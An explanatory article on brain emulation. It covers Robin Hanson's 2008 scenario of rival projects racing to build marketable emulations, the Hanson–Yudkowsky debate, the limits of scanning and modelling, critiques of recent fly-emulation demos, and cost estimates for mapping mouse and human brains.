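# The race to build marketable brain emulations: from the first working emulation to a product

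## What a brain emulation is, and the race Robin Hanson described in 2008

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. No one has built one of a human brain. A good emulation would remember the life of the person it came from, hold a conversation and do that person's job, and its owner could copy it like any other software. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a short account of how rival projects might race to build such models and sell their labour. He wrote it during a public debate about artificial intelligence, to examine whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to take over the world.

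### Emulation, simulation and trained AI

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers have complete connectomes only for very small animals, such as a roundworm and the fruit fly.

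The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer imitates the machine's processor and memory so that the old software runs unchanged, but it does not model the electronics inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Their basic proposal is to scan the structure of one particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their usage, an emulation has to reach the same results as the original by the same internal steps, while a simulation only has to match the results.

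They also gave a stricter definition. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

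This definition is hard for a brain emulation to meet, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs diverge completely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which an emulation must respond as the original person plausibly could but need not predict what that person will actually say. A brain keeps working despite a good deal of noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would meet this standard.

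*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. However capable it is, AI trained on data differs from an emulation because developers adjust it until its outputs fit their examples or goals, which doesn't require its inner workings to resemble those of any particular brain.

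Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, provided they had a database of its low-level parts and knew the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They conceded that the builders would need some understanding of function to know which data matter and how to test the result.

### Scanning, modelling and running

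Scanning records the brain's structure, and present methods destroy the brain in the process. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a shorter web version of their survey. Electron microscopes show shapes and connections well but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

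Modelling turns the record into equations with the right values. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or can follow the flow of charged particles through different parts of the cell. The scan alone does not determine many of the equations' values, and recordings from living neurons help to estimate them. The model also needs update rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience. Without them an emulation could not learn, and so would be much less useful as a worker.

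Running an emulation means computing the equations, which takes processing power, memory, fast links between processors, and a simulated body and surroundings for the emulated brain to act in. The running cost is the price of the computing needed to run one emulation for one hour of clock time. An emulation's speed is the number of subjective hours it lives through in one hour of clock time, so real time is a speed of 1. Hanson (2012) assumed in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that running cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range. On that assumption, an emulation at a speed of 4 costs about four times as much per clock hour as one at a speed of 1 and does four hours' work in that time, so an employer should compare wages with the cost per hour of work done.

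Hanson has called a human brain emulation an "upload", a "bot" and an "em". In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to "upload" themselves before anyone made a human-level AI. He wrote "bots" in the 2008 post, then suggested "ems" in the comments, and that name stuck.

### The debate of November 2008

Hanson's opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a long series of blog posts, the two argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". If it could, a single project might overtake the rest of the world before anyone reacted, and much would then depend on the project's goals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a selection of the comments.

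Hanson approached the question through the economics of competition. On 12 November he imagined a company, UberTool, that would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the few big ones that Engelbart had. On 16 November he listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and smaller when competitors can learn about each other's work.

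"Emulations Go Foom" followed on 22 November and applied this thinking to what Hanson called "the AI scenario I understand best". For the engineering he relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had published that year. The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop that Hanson attended, which had deliberately left aside social and economic consequences. It has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the methods and find out how much detail an emulation needs. In the second, once they have an automated pipeline from tissue sample to working model, they apply it to larger and larger brains, ending with a human one.

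Hanson's race starts late in that programme, when investors already expect a human emulation to be feasible soon. In the post, he assumes, without arguing for it, that emulation is possible and near, and considers what people with money would do.

### The race, stage by stage

Investors first estimate how likely they are to produce bots of various quality and cost, given a starting date, a budget and a strategy. A bot that costs more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed, has little direct value. Hanson thought exclusive rights to a bot that undercut most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. In this sense, an emulation is marketable if its work costs less than that of the human workers it would replace.

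Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He argued that society might gain from such a project even at a trillion dollars, but that investors would keep only a small part of the gain, and nobody able to direct that much money would believe the people asking for it. The groups that did try would know that copycats might profit more than they did, but the prize would still tempt them.

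The projects spend first on fidelity, which is how closely the emulation matches the original brain in modelled detail and in behaviour. They aim for a functioning emulation, meaning one that people can talk to and that is recognisably sane and cooperative, whatever it costs to run. Most projects fail within a decade because few investors tolerate ten years of losses, and the others learn from those failures what not to try.

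Hanson found it hard to see how the first project to succeed could be much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. Rivals that had taken a very different approach would have to retool before they could copy the winner, which would lengthen its lead. But he could not imagine that there were many different approaches, and he expected news of even a very expensive success to draw enormous investment into the race. His point about approaches is weak support for so specific a number, because it rests on what one economist could imagine about engineering that nobody had yet done.

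The leader now has to make its bot cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts, checking each time that the bot is still sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten easily, but to find further savings hard to come by soon after. He thought most of the savings would come from many small improvements. In the comments, he explained that he was measuring them from a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary.

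Somebody starts selling bots when the cost of one falls well below the wages of a profession whose members are available to scan. Selling might leak secrets, but Hanson thought the revenue would be too large to resist. Regulators and customers could take months or years to accept bots. The seller may not be the project that made the first working bot, and the first project to reach a marketable cost may not be the first to reach the much lower costs that bring larger revenues.

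After that the whole economy speeds up. Owners put fast bots to work on the most valuable problems, including how to make better bots and computer chips, and make as many workers as they can use. Growth settles at a new, faster rate, as Hanson said it had after farming and industry arrived. The post gives no figure for that rate, but in the 2012 talk Hanson suggested that an economy able to manufacture its own workers might double every month or week, while today's takes about fifteen years.

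### Assumptions and objections

In this story the leader makes trillions and does not take over the world. A leading nation might come to dominate as Britain once did, but Hanson thought self-interest would still restrain the powerful from wrecking everyone else. That outcome depends on several conditions, some of which he spelled out only when commenters pressed him:

- No other form of machine intelligence exists.
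- The projects mainly seek profit, so they choose people to scan for their sanity as bots and their high-wage skills, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal to the project.
- Information leaks between projects. Hanson attributed humanity's vast lead over other animals mainly to the difficulty of passing innovations across the species boundary, and noted that farmers and industrialists, whose innovations did leak, had far smaller leads.
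- There is no strong world government and no powerful cartel.

In a note added to the post, Hanson listed several legal positions that bots might occupy, from free minds renting their bodies to the property of their makers, and said his conclusions did not depend much on which was most common. The 2012 talk uses lightly regulated competition as economists' standard baseline for asking what a regulation or a concentration of power would change. He did not claim that governments would not intervene.

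Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, disputed that the lead would be short. He argued that a project could copy a few loyal experts into a united workforce of millions, and that governments would seize any private project that got that far. Yudkowsky disputed the cost-cutting stage because he thought any technology that could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane could also upgrade it. The economist James Miller, the other guest, disputed that the race would be commercial. He expected someone to build an extremely expensive first emulation for the prestige, and governments then to spend trillions on rival national programmes.

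Hanson complained that his critics were mostly attacking his social science, and that they predicted war by assuming everyone would expect one. He had a point about some of the comments, but Yudkowsky's objection is about engineering and doesn't depend on a war.

Much of the disagreement is about quantities. These include how much fidelity a first working emulation needs, what it would cost, and how many projects would fail before one succeeded. It is also disputed how fast the running cost would fall afterwards, where it would stop falling, and whether rivals would catch the leader within a year or so or one project could stay far ahead.

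## What a first functioning emulation needs

Nobody knows which details of a brain an emulation could leave out and still work. The direct way to find out is to remove a detail from a working emulation and see whether it still behaves normally, which a project can't do until it has a working emulation. This supports the order of events in Hanson's scenario, where projects first emulate the brain in high detail and later remove the detail they don't need.

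Engineers can remove detail from the model, but they cannot add detail that the scan missed, because scanning destroys the brain. A team that is unsure which details matter has to choose what to record before it scans. If it chooses wrongly, it may destroy the brain without recording what the emulation needs.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that builders would have to convince a good emulation that it was an emulation, because it would remember being the original human a moment earlier. He expected that making one would require a good model of every kind of brain cell and a scan in "fine spatial and chemical detail", a phrase that doesn't specify how fine the detail must be.

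### Levels of detail

A point neuron is about the simplest model that still produces spikes. In its most common form, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single voltage V represents the whole cell and follows the equation τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I. The input I raises or lowers the voltage. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value V_rest at a rate set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V resets, and every downstream neuron receives an input whose size depends on the strength of the synapse. For this kind of model, the scan has to show which neurons connect, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and roughly how strong it is.

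A multi-compartment model cuts the neuron's branches into segments, gives each segment its own voltage and calculates how charged particles flow through channels in the membrane. It can capture computation within a single branch, which a point neuron averages away. The extra detail takes roughly a hundred times as much computing and requires much more data from the scan. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a full calculation would need, including the complete shape of the cell's branches and the concentration of each of dozens of kinds of ion channel.

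A more detailed model, at the molecular level, follows the proteins and messenger molecules inside each synapse. The scan would then have to record their types, amounts and positions, and perhaps their chemical states.

Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons (at least 90% in the full survey, 95% in the web version), follow an accurate connectome and distinguish the main cell types. It may use point neurons, but it must run on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these criteria is only a candidate and may still match the original brain poorly. The web version's criteria don't include learning, so a model that could never form a new memory would qualify.

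Nobody knows how far above this minimum a human emulation must go. The usual wiring diagram omits several things whose importance is poorly understood, including gap junctions (electrical connections between some neurons), glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to find out what a faithful model needs by collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. If that programme succeeds, the first human project would have to guess less about which details to include than Hanson supposed.

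### Scanning a brain

Telling individual synapses apart takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, according to the 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Its author wrote it with help from an AI model and drew mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues. Electron microscopes reach this resolution easily and have produced nearly all the existing connectomes. Cutting a human brain into sections about 30 nanometres thick would produce 30 or 40 million of them.

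Electron microscopes are poor at showing chemical differences. The receptor proteins that determine how a synapse responds look alike in the images, even when they do different things. Technicians can attach markers to chosen proteins, but only to one or two kinds in each tissue section.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out structures the size of a synapse. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel and swell it, by a factor of 16 to 24 in the most powerful versions. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes attach to particular proteins, so one pass can show four to six kinds of protein as well as the anatomy, and repeated staining can bring the total to about twenty. Researchers have also tried giving each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell.

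A leading version of the technique, called LICONN, resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, according to the forum post, a single microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain, or about 16,000 if the method were paired with faster optics. Those optics exist, but not yet at the required resolution.

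Twenty kinds of protein is still a small number. The roundworm has genes for over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals, and for about 150 receptors that may detect them. A project might stain for only a few markers, use them to identify each cell's type, and assume that cells of the same type work alike. That assumption needs testing, and it would have to hold closely enough to preserve the differences between one person's brain and another's.

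Both methods start with a dead, chemically fixed brain, which keeps still, so microscopes can take years to image it. Instruments that work on living brains are far too coarse. Functional MRI distinguishes details of about 100 micrometres, several thousand times larger than needed, and the MRI signal from a very small volume is lost in noise. Two-photon microscopy, which makes fluorescent molecules glow with laser light, distinguishes details of about one micrometre but reaches only about a millimetre deep because tissue scatters light.

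So mistakes in a scan can be permanent. The team may discover afterwards that it never stained for an important molecule, that its images of one region were too coarse, or that swelling the tissue distorted part of it. The team could scan another person with a better procedure, but it could not rescan the first. The forum post concludes that a team would want to scan and emulate at least one complete mouse brain first, and probably several.

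### Whether a still brain contains the person

A scan records the brain's structure at one moment but not its activity. There is good evidence that long-term memory survives the loss of activity. In some operations surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that long-term memory and personality survive without major change. Some avalanche survivors have recovered similarly after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memory probably depends on activity, so an emulation might wake up without memory of its last few minutes.

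This evidence doesn't identify the structures that hold the memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists on that question. About 70% of those who answered agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in wiring and synaptic strength, rather than molecular details. Yet when asked about particular features, a majority thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If they are right, an electron microscope scan alone would not be enough to read out a memory.

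Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about a brain preserved with chemical fixation followed by deep cooling, supposing that everything went well. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that its structure would in theory be enough for a successful emulation. When respondents were asked whether anyone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from such a brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%. Greater expertise made no significant difference to people's views on whether structure alone holds memories. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the larger group of neuroscientists contacted replied, and people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Still, the results make it hard to claim that neuroscientists regard the question of whether a scan is enough as settled.

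### Modelling over milliseconds and over months

The scan records the brain's state at one moment, so the model has to include the rules by which that state changes. Over milliseconds, neurons add up their inputs and fire. Researchers have tested the equations for this against real cells for decades, and simple neuron models reproduce observed spikes reasonably well where recordings exist. This fast processing also seems to tolerate considerable damage, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak.

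Slower changes in synapses are harder to model. Recent activity makes a synapse stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Over minutes to hours, longer-lasting processes raise or lower its strength, and over days to weeks neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it depends on and the less well researchers understand it.

Most brain models leave out the slow changes and keep every synapse at a fixed strength. The forum post estimates that a human emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Such an emulation of an accountant could probably answer a question about tax law or describe the accountant's first office, but it could not remember a client's name once the conversation had moved on, or learn last month's new rules. An employer might restart it from the same saved state for every question,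 but that would limit it to tasks that take a few minutes and don't depend on earlier ones.

A frozen emulation, which cannot learn, would pass a loose reading of Hanson's test because people could talk to it, but it would still be far from a product. In Hanson's scenario, getting from the first functioning emulation to the first marketable one is mainly a matter of cutting costs, which assumes that the functioning one can already learn. If a frozen emulation came first, its makers would also have to solve the large scientific problem of making it learn before they had anything to sell.

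The update rules are hard to work out partly because researchers can't follow particular synapses in an intact brain for days in enough detail. The microscopes that show all the relevant detail require dead tissue, so they capture only a single moment. Existing models of learning reproduce how synapses respond to standard experimental stimulation, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a normal day. They also have no inputs for hormones, sleep or stress, all of which affect what a brain retains.

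A project needs a large table of cases, each listing a neuron's type and state, the inputs it received, and its new state some time later. The project could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to measure what had changed. Or it could simulate synapses molecule by molecule and derive simpler rules from the results, though with present methods each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. Nobody knows whether a million measurements would be enough or a hundred million. According to the post, large-scale measurements of brain activity probably could not replace this work, because many different rules for synapses would produce the same averages.

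Most of the difference between two people probably lies in their wiring rather than their update rules. If so, researchers would need to do much of the work on the rules only once, and could reuse the results for every later scan with some adjustment for the person's genes.

### What researchers have built so far

No one has yet faithfully emulated any animal. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues to show how much of each brain researchers had mapped as of 2025 and how much of it they could then record at once.

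| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in several individuals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | tens of thousands of neurons |
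| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | very small samples in hospital patients |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but four decades later no one has faithfully emulated it. Good recordings came late and remain limited. In one of the larger sets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, but only for 16 minutes per session and at fewer than two images per second.

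The wiring diagram is also an incomplete guide to what the neurons do. Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that a connectome alone will be enough, especially because biologists know the worm's connectome better than any other animal's.

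OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its whole body. Its modellers had measurements for only a few of the channels, so they took other values from related channels in different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons drive its body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a newer model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds this feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. It doesn't represent any individual worm. Its synapses are also fixed, so it can't learn, as real worms do, which smells go with food and which with harm.

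The fly results are more encouraging. A connectome of the adult female brain, completed in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a working model with a very simple method. They gave every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. As Mineault explains, they set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to w_ij = k·A_ij, where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory, and k is a single constant for the whole brain that they found by trial and error.

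The model left out differences in cell shape, the dynamics of neurotransmitters and much else. Even so, when Shiu and colleagues activated sensory neurons in it, such as those that respond to sugar, it predicted which other neurons would become active, and it identified pathways behind feeding and grooming. Lappalainen and colleagues separately modelled the fly's visual system from its wiring, and their predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments. So the wiring of some circuits reveals a lot about their function.

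Wiring may determine less of what a human brain does. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what a circuit does, whereas learning shapes much of the function of mammalian cortex. A level of detail that is enough for a fly's feeding circuit could therefore be too low for a person's professional skills.

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' model to a virtual fly body and released a video of the fly walking, grooming and eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal". Shiu holds equity in Eon and co-authored the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

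*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the same month, explains how the demonstration worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in the brain model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and translated it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left". The body moved, which changed what the fly sensed, and the cycle repeated.

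But the virtual body's built-in controllers, not the brain model, produced the leg movements for walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon's system had none of these neurons. The company acknowledged much of this in a technical post, where it also described the visual activity shown in the video as "somewhat decorative".

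The essay's central criticism is that a short script could have replaced the brain. A program that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. This is a good reason to give the video little weight as evidence about the brain model, whatever activity occurred inside it. Andregg answered that uploading comes in levels. By that standard, the earlier model would have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so would any other model that uses real wiring.

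The Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with some help from Google, has released a connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that was previously missing from the data. In September 2026 people used it to post videos of fly brains apparently playing the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had learned a single music track, failed on others and made little use of what the fly saw. In other cases programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome model itself until it did what they wanted. With enough training, many kinds of network can succeed at a game, so success is very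 weak evidence that the fly's own wiring produced the play.

Work on mammals is much less advanced. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. However, the synapses were detected by software, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small share of the neurons. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres, 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. In the human sample, people have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

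A group at Fudan University has run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Nobody has a human connectome, so the group had to guess how the individual neurons connect. Zanichelli and colleagues treat such human-scale runs, which use simplified neurons, as tests of whether the computing is feasible. The runs show that computers can handle a network of that size, but a network with guessed wiring doesn't hold any person's memories or skills.

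Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. They would give the first real evidence of how much detail an emulation needs.

### Testing a human emulation

In Hanson's account, builders know they have succeeded when they have an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. A conversation would expose gross faults, such as incoherent speech or hallucinations, but it wouldn't prove that the system contained anybody's brain, since AI chatbots can also converse well. The builders would need to know that the talk came from the scanned structure and not from software they had trained to fill the gaps. The same problem arose with Eon's fly, whose leg movements could have come from trained software.

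Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test for animal models. A model should predict neural activity that its builders did not use to fit it, respond correctly when neurons are artificially switched on or off, and produce the right behaviour in a body. The field has no agreed standard yet. Most of these tests will be unavailable for a human emulation, because nobody can record more than a tiny sample of a living person's neurons, and the original cannot be compared with the emulation after the scan.

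Builders could at least test memory. Before the scan, a volunteer could learn a password or a route through a maze that nobody else knew, and the emulation could try to recall it. Success would show that the scan had captured a memory and that the model could retrieve it, but it would be little evidence that the emulation could learn anything new. The same experiment would work with a trained fly, and a fly model that passed would be far more impressive than one that walks.

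Personality is harder to check, because a faithful emulation need only respond in ways the original plausibly could. Testers would need many conversations with the emulation and the help of people who had known the volunteer well.

If the emulation refuses to work, it may be faulty, or it may be an accurate copy of someone who has changed their mind. The project might not be able to tell which from the emulation's behaviour alone, but this would be easier if it had chosen a volunteer whose reactions were well known.

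Errors in the update rules would take longest to show. Small changes in brain chemistry can have lasting effects on people. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepine sedatives impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. These effects suggest, according to the forum post, that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably stay coherent but diverge from the original, much as a person might after years of taking a drug. People would still recognise it, but its learning, moods and personality would change. Worse errors might push it into states that no living brain can reach, where nobody can predict its behaviour.

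An employer might tolerate some drift if the work stayed good. The owners could also restore an earlier saved copy, but they would lose whatever the emulation had learned since. Yudkowsky listed a lot of smart people "all slowly going insane in the same way" among the likely troubles of emulations. The similarity matters most for a business, because copies of one emulation share the same update rules, so a fault that takes a year of experience to appear could affect all of them at about the same time.

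The only sure test for a fault of that kind is to run the emulation for a year of subjective time. An emulation faster than real time would finish the test sooner, but the first ones are likely to be slow. Builders could look for the same fault earlier by running mouse or monkey emulations for long periods to see whether learning stays stable. They would still have to run the human emulation to learn whether its judgement and temper held up over a year of work.

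## Who would fund a project, and why most would fail

A project would have to spend money for years on scanning and modelling a human brain before it had an emulation to test, let alone sell. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) treated the decision to start as a bet in which an investor pays an entry cost for a small chance of a very large prize. His example was a 1% chance, with an entry cost of either a trillion dollars or a billion.

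### The arithmetic of entry

A project breaks even on average when its probability of success times the value of success equals its cost. A $1 trillion project with a 1% chance of success therefore pays off for society only if success is worth at least $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the whole world economy. Decades of cheap skilled labour, in any quantity, could well be worth that much.

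An investor who captures a share s of the value breaks even when p × s × V = C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the world, and C is the project's cost. Suppose success is worth $100 trillion to the world and the project's owners keep 1% of that, or $1 trillion. If the chance of success is 1%, society could gain from the project at any cost up to $1 trillion, but a profit-seeking investor would spend no more than $10 billion.

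Much of the missing 99% would go to employers and their customers, because competition would push the price of an emulation's work well below its value to them. Some would go to copycats, who Hanson thought would probably profit more than the pioneers. If each project costs $1 billion and has a 1% chance of success, pioneers spend an average of $100 billion per success. A copycat can wait for a success, learn which kind of scan and which equations worked, and avoid paying for the failures. Patents might delay copycats, but Carl Shulman, in his exchange with Hanson, called intellectual property rights insecure and expected competition to drive down returns once the technology was on sale.

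At the lower price of $1 billion, the investor needs to capture only $100 billion. Hanson valued exclusive rights to a cheap bot at many trillions, so his argument has room for error. But it ignores how long the investor has to wait. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year needs about $260 billion after ten years, and one who wants 20% a year needs about $620 billion. Exclusive rights would still be worth more than either amount, but a small share of a competitive market might not.

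Some backers might not need a profit. James Miller expected someone to pay for the first emulation for the sake of prestige. In his reply to Hanson, he imagined a group with $300 million renting computing power at off-peak times instead of buying a machine. He roughly estimated that this would give the group the use of $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that it had made an emulation. He considered only hardware and software and left out the scan, which on present estimates would cost far more than $300 million.

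### Telling a sound project from a hopeless one

Hanson's other reason for ruling out a trillion-dollar backer was that there are "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around".

Suppose a hundred teams each ask for $1 trillion and claim a 1% chance of success, but only one claim is sound and the other ninety-nine teams have no chance. A backer who can't tell them apart and picks one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so success would now have to be worth $10,000 trillion to justify the bet. At Hanson's lower price of $1 billion, the required payoff would rise from $100 billion to $10 trillion, which could also deter investors.

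Expert reviewers could help, but there are few of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation. Many of the people best able to judge a proposal would work for the applicant or one of its rivals.

Investors can easily misread the field. When the venture capital firm Untapped Ventures announced its stake in Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, its post contained serious factual errors. The post said the whole mouse brain had recently been mapped, when researchers had mapped only one cubic millimetre of it. It also said the roundworm was the only animal with a complete connectome, although the fruit fly's was already finished. The funding round was only $3.5 million, and a firm can make a good investment for bad reasons. But if a specialist technology investor can make these mistakes, a finance ministry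 or a pension fund could make them with much larger sums.

### What the work would cost now

Costs are best documented for mapping. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron.

Mouse neurons cost more because they are larger and have more branches, so people need longer to correct the software's tracing, which is called proofreading. Max Schons, who led the project behind that survey, writes in an essay for Asimov Press that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. He puts the price at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Sven Truckenbrodt gives similar figures of 30 hours and £1,000 in a fellowship pitch.

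In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the reconstruction another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would need to run for about five years, the images would fill about 500 petabytes, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. That is about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, less than a tenth of the time Schons and Truckenbrodt report. Unless Wellcome assumed much less correction, even its high estimate was probably too low for the methods of the time.

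By 2026 Schons saw a way to map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy can replace electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein barcodes that give neurons different colours, so software confuses them less often. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained to recognise what real neurons look like, rejects implausible joins between fragments and cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

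Proofreading made up more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map, according to E11 Bio (2024), so most of the saving has to come from reducing that work. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by eighty gives about $90–260 million, so PATHFINDER alone would not bring the total down to $100 million. The $100 million claim also depends on barcodes and cheaper imaging working at full scale, and nobody has yet tried the combination on a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits the arithmetic better.

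The table gives the estimates in Schons's essay for each step up to a human brain.

| Goal | Estimated cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's | about $100 million | three to eight years |
| Map a mouse brain | $100 million to a few hundred million | about five years |
| Emulate a mouse brain | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| Map a human brain | about $100 billion for the first, tens of billions for later ones | no date |
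| Emulate a human brain | tens of billions | late 2040s |

These are guesses by one well-informed researcher, who calls the dates and budgets for emulation optimistic. He says the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten more years, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His estimate for the human map alone is also higher than his estimate for the complete human emulation. The map estimate assumes today's equipment prices, so the lower total makes sense only if those prices fall a long way by the 2040s.

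Google Research expects a human connectome to require as much as a zettabyte of data, or a billion terabytes, which is more than existing technology can handle. Even at $10 a terabyte, storing one copy that large would cost $10 billion.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to combine data from many individuals. This is a problem for Hanson's scenario, in which the product is a copy of one skilled person. A generic brain might have no training in law or engineering, so its owners would have to educate it. A project to copy a particular lawyer would require funding a harder kind of emulation than the one in the table.

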